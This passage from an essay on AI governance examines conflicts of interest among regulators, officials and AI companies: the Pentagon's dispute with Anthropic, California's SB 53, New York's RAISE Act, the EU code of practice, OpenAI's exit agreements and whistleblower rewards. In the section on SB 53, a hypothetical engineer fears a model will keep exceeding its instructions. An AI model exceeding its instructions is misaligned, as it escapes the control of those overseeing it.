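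An AI company hiring from a regulator might want either. People already move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement California's AI law, notes that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them did anything wrong. An agency that refused to hire anyone with industry connections would struggle to understand a frontier model. It would also struggle to keep its experts, since an official on $200,000 a year would need 220 years to earn the $44 million that the average Anthropic employee holds in shares.

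Companies also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic may believe in those safeguards, but it would also gain from rules that made its rivals adopt practices it already follows.

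Donations buy access. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials attended more than three times as often when the office knew the visitors were donors. Showing that money changes votes is much harder, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. In New York, the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The industry had lobbied against the bill, but the governor also had a legitimate reason to want a law that matched California's.

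### When the government wants the model

Stigler worried that officials would serve the companies they regulated. A government may also want something from an AI company for itself, as the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows.

The department had agreed in 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million for its services. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products.

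Anthropic sued under two laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

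The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army has good reason not to depend on a system that its maker could alter during a war. But the department was also a customer that wanted fewer restrictions, and it punished a supplier for refusing to remove them. If the same administration decided which frontier models were safe to release, a developer in a contract dispute might reasonably fear a slow review, and a more compliant developer might hope for a quick one. CSIS notes that the administration has also used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

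The administration also has an interest in speed. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against the leading developers if they tried to slow AI down. In September Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed an investigation into several of these companies. Days later Trump appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relationship with them. Ferguson has a conflict of interest even if he has no money at stake, because he owes the commission an impartial investigation while also serving on the Force to further the administration's policy of winning the AI race.

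Legal protection for independent officials has weakened. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that the administration has won *Trump v. Slaughter* and reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. Hegel and Weber relied on secure careers to keep officials disinterested. If a president favours fast releases, a safety official could face the same pressure as the employee in the threshold model, who approves a risky release to keep a job.

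Legislators could reduce these conflicts by separating the officials who test models from those who buy them, and by letting a developer appeal a refusal in court. Anthropic has won one court ruling and lost another so far, but both came months after the government acted.

### What the new laws require of overseers

Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

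Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act will also create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

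| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025, with fines possible under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company | The company |
| Outside review of a model | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used any | Optional | Required, with exceptions |
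| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the release example, SB 53 would let the company launch on time as long as it followed its own framework. If the framework prevented this, the company could amend it and publish its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is a small deterrent to a company like Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

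Schwarcz and Wolff nonetheless defend California's decision to put disclosure before liability. They point out that most companies did not have to report cyberattacks, so for two decades nobody knew which defences worked. Reports of AI incidents would give regulators and insurers the data they lack. This is a good reason to require reports, but not a reason to keep the penalty for hiding an incident so small.

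The European code goes further on outside review. Independent evaluators must test the riskiest models alongside the developer's own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer still chooses the evaluator, with the same consequences as when companies choose their auditors. The code also asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk at board level, and to give the staff who assess risk enough independence and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It is the only one of these rules that addresses what overseers gain from a launch, but it doesn't limit how many shares they can hold.

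### Paying former employees to keep quiet

Most of these duties depend on the company telling the truth about its tests, and its own employees are best placed to contradict it. Until May 2024 OpenAI gave its employees a strong reason to stay silent. That month Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the company shares or similar rights they had already earned as part of their pay.

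This was a powerful threat because nobody could sell OpenAI's equity on an open market. Employees could sell only when the company arranged a sale, and the company could exclude any former employee from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

After the report, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises. The agreements may still have had an effect, because OpenAI would not have needed to take back equity from people who complied. Nobody can know what those who signed would otherwise have said.

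A public listing weakens this kind of control, because employees can sell their shares through a broker. Anthropic's employees can now begin to do so, while OpenAI's employees still depend on sales that the company approves.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate or correct the problem. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter.

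This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and many of the engineers who might notice a problem first, although they may have rights under California's general whistleblower law. It also covers a narrow set of dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In the release example, an engineer who thinks the model will keep exceeding its instructions might find it hard to show that this meets the definition. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had skipped a test that its own framework required.

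The law also does nothing about punishments that are hard to prove, such as a dull assignment or a poor reference. Protected employees can sue, but a lawsuit may take years, and during that time other employers in a small industry will be deciding whether to hire them.

### What rewards change

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposes fraud and why. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more of them than the SEC did.

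Employees knew more than outsiders but suffered heavily for speaking up. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. Dyck, Morse and Zingales were surprised that so many came forward.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so the law applies to many health-care frauds. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds but only 14% of the others. Rewards plausibly explain much of this large gap, though health care may differ from other industries in other ways, and the study could not include undiscovered frauds.

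A similar reward for reports about AI would need penalties large enough to pay for it. SB 53 offers no reward, and 30% of its maximum penalty would be $300,000. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose $440,000 if the report lowered the share price by 1%, before counting the risk to their career. With a penalty of $1 billion, a 30% reward would be $300 million.

The SEC already pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. An Anthropic employee who knew that the company had lied to investors about a safety test could apply for an award. But the programme protects investors, and a company can satisfy investors by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's prospectus warns of catastrophic risks to humanity.

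Small rewards for reporting misconduct may be worse than none. In 2010, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked Americans how they would respond to misconduct at work under different laws. When people found the misconduct morally outrageous, a duty to report motivated them about as well as money, and a low payment could put them off reporting. When they were less outraged, they needed a large reward. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the fraud cases, but these fit the pattern of crowding out. Legal protection and a duty to report may therefore be enough to get employees to report a concealed disaster, while money would matter more for an ambiguous test result that most colleagues would tend to overlook.

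### False and self-interested reports

The evidence from fraud suggests that weak or invented reports from people seeking rewards are a manageable problem. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that courts dismissed a larger share of cases in health care, where rewards were available. In 2021, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared American courts that were more and less generous to whistleblowers, and found that better prospects of a reward brought more lawsuits and a higher share of settlements. If the extra lawsuits had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen.

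Reporting is harder in AI because an honest employee can easily be wrong about what a test means. Suppose a year's work produces 200 disputed results, ten of which involve a serious danger. Employees honestly report eight of those ten, along with 5% of the other 190, or about ten harmless results. More than half of the 18 reports are then mistaken.

Investigating all 18 reports would still be worthwhile. If each investigation cost $1 million and each of the eight real dangers carried an expected harm of $2 billion, the regulator would spend $18 million to avert $16 billion of harm. But if every report automatically delayed a launch for a month at a cost of $1 billion, the delays would cost $18 billion, more than the harm they prevented. A report should therefore lead to a quick investigation, and only its result should delay a launch.

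Some reports will come from people with a grudge, a job offer from a rival or a bet against the company's shares. Such motives are a reason to check the documents these people provide, but the documents may still be genuine. Rewards can also tempt people to wait while the harm and the eventual penalty grow. The False Claims Act discourages this by generally paying only the first person to sue over a fraud, and the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

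An employee who carelessly gives test records to a newspaper may also reveal a method to attackers or a secret to competitors. SB 53 limits that danger by protecting reports to officials but not to the press. The public therefore depends on those officials to understand a disputed test and to act on it, even when their own government wants the model released.
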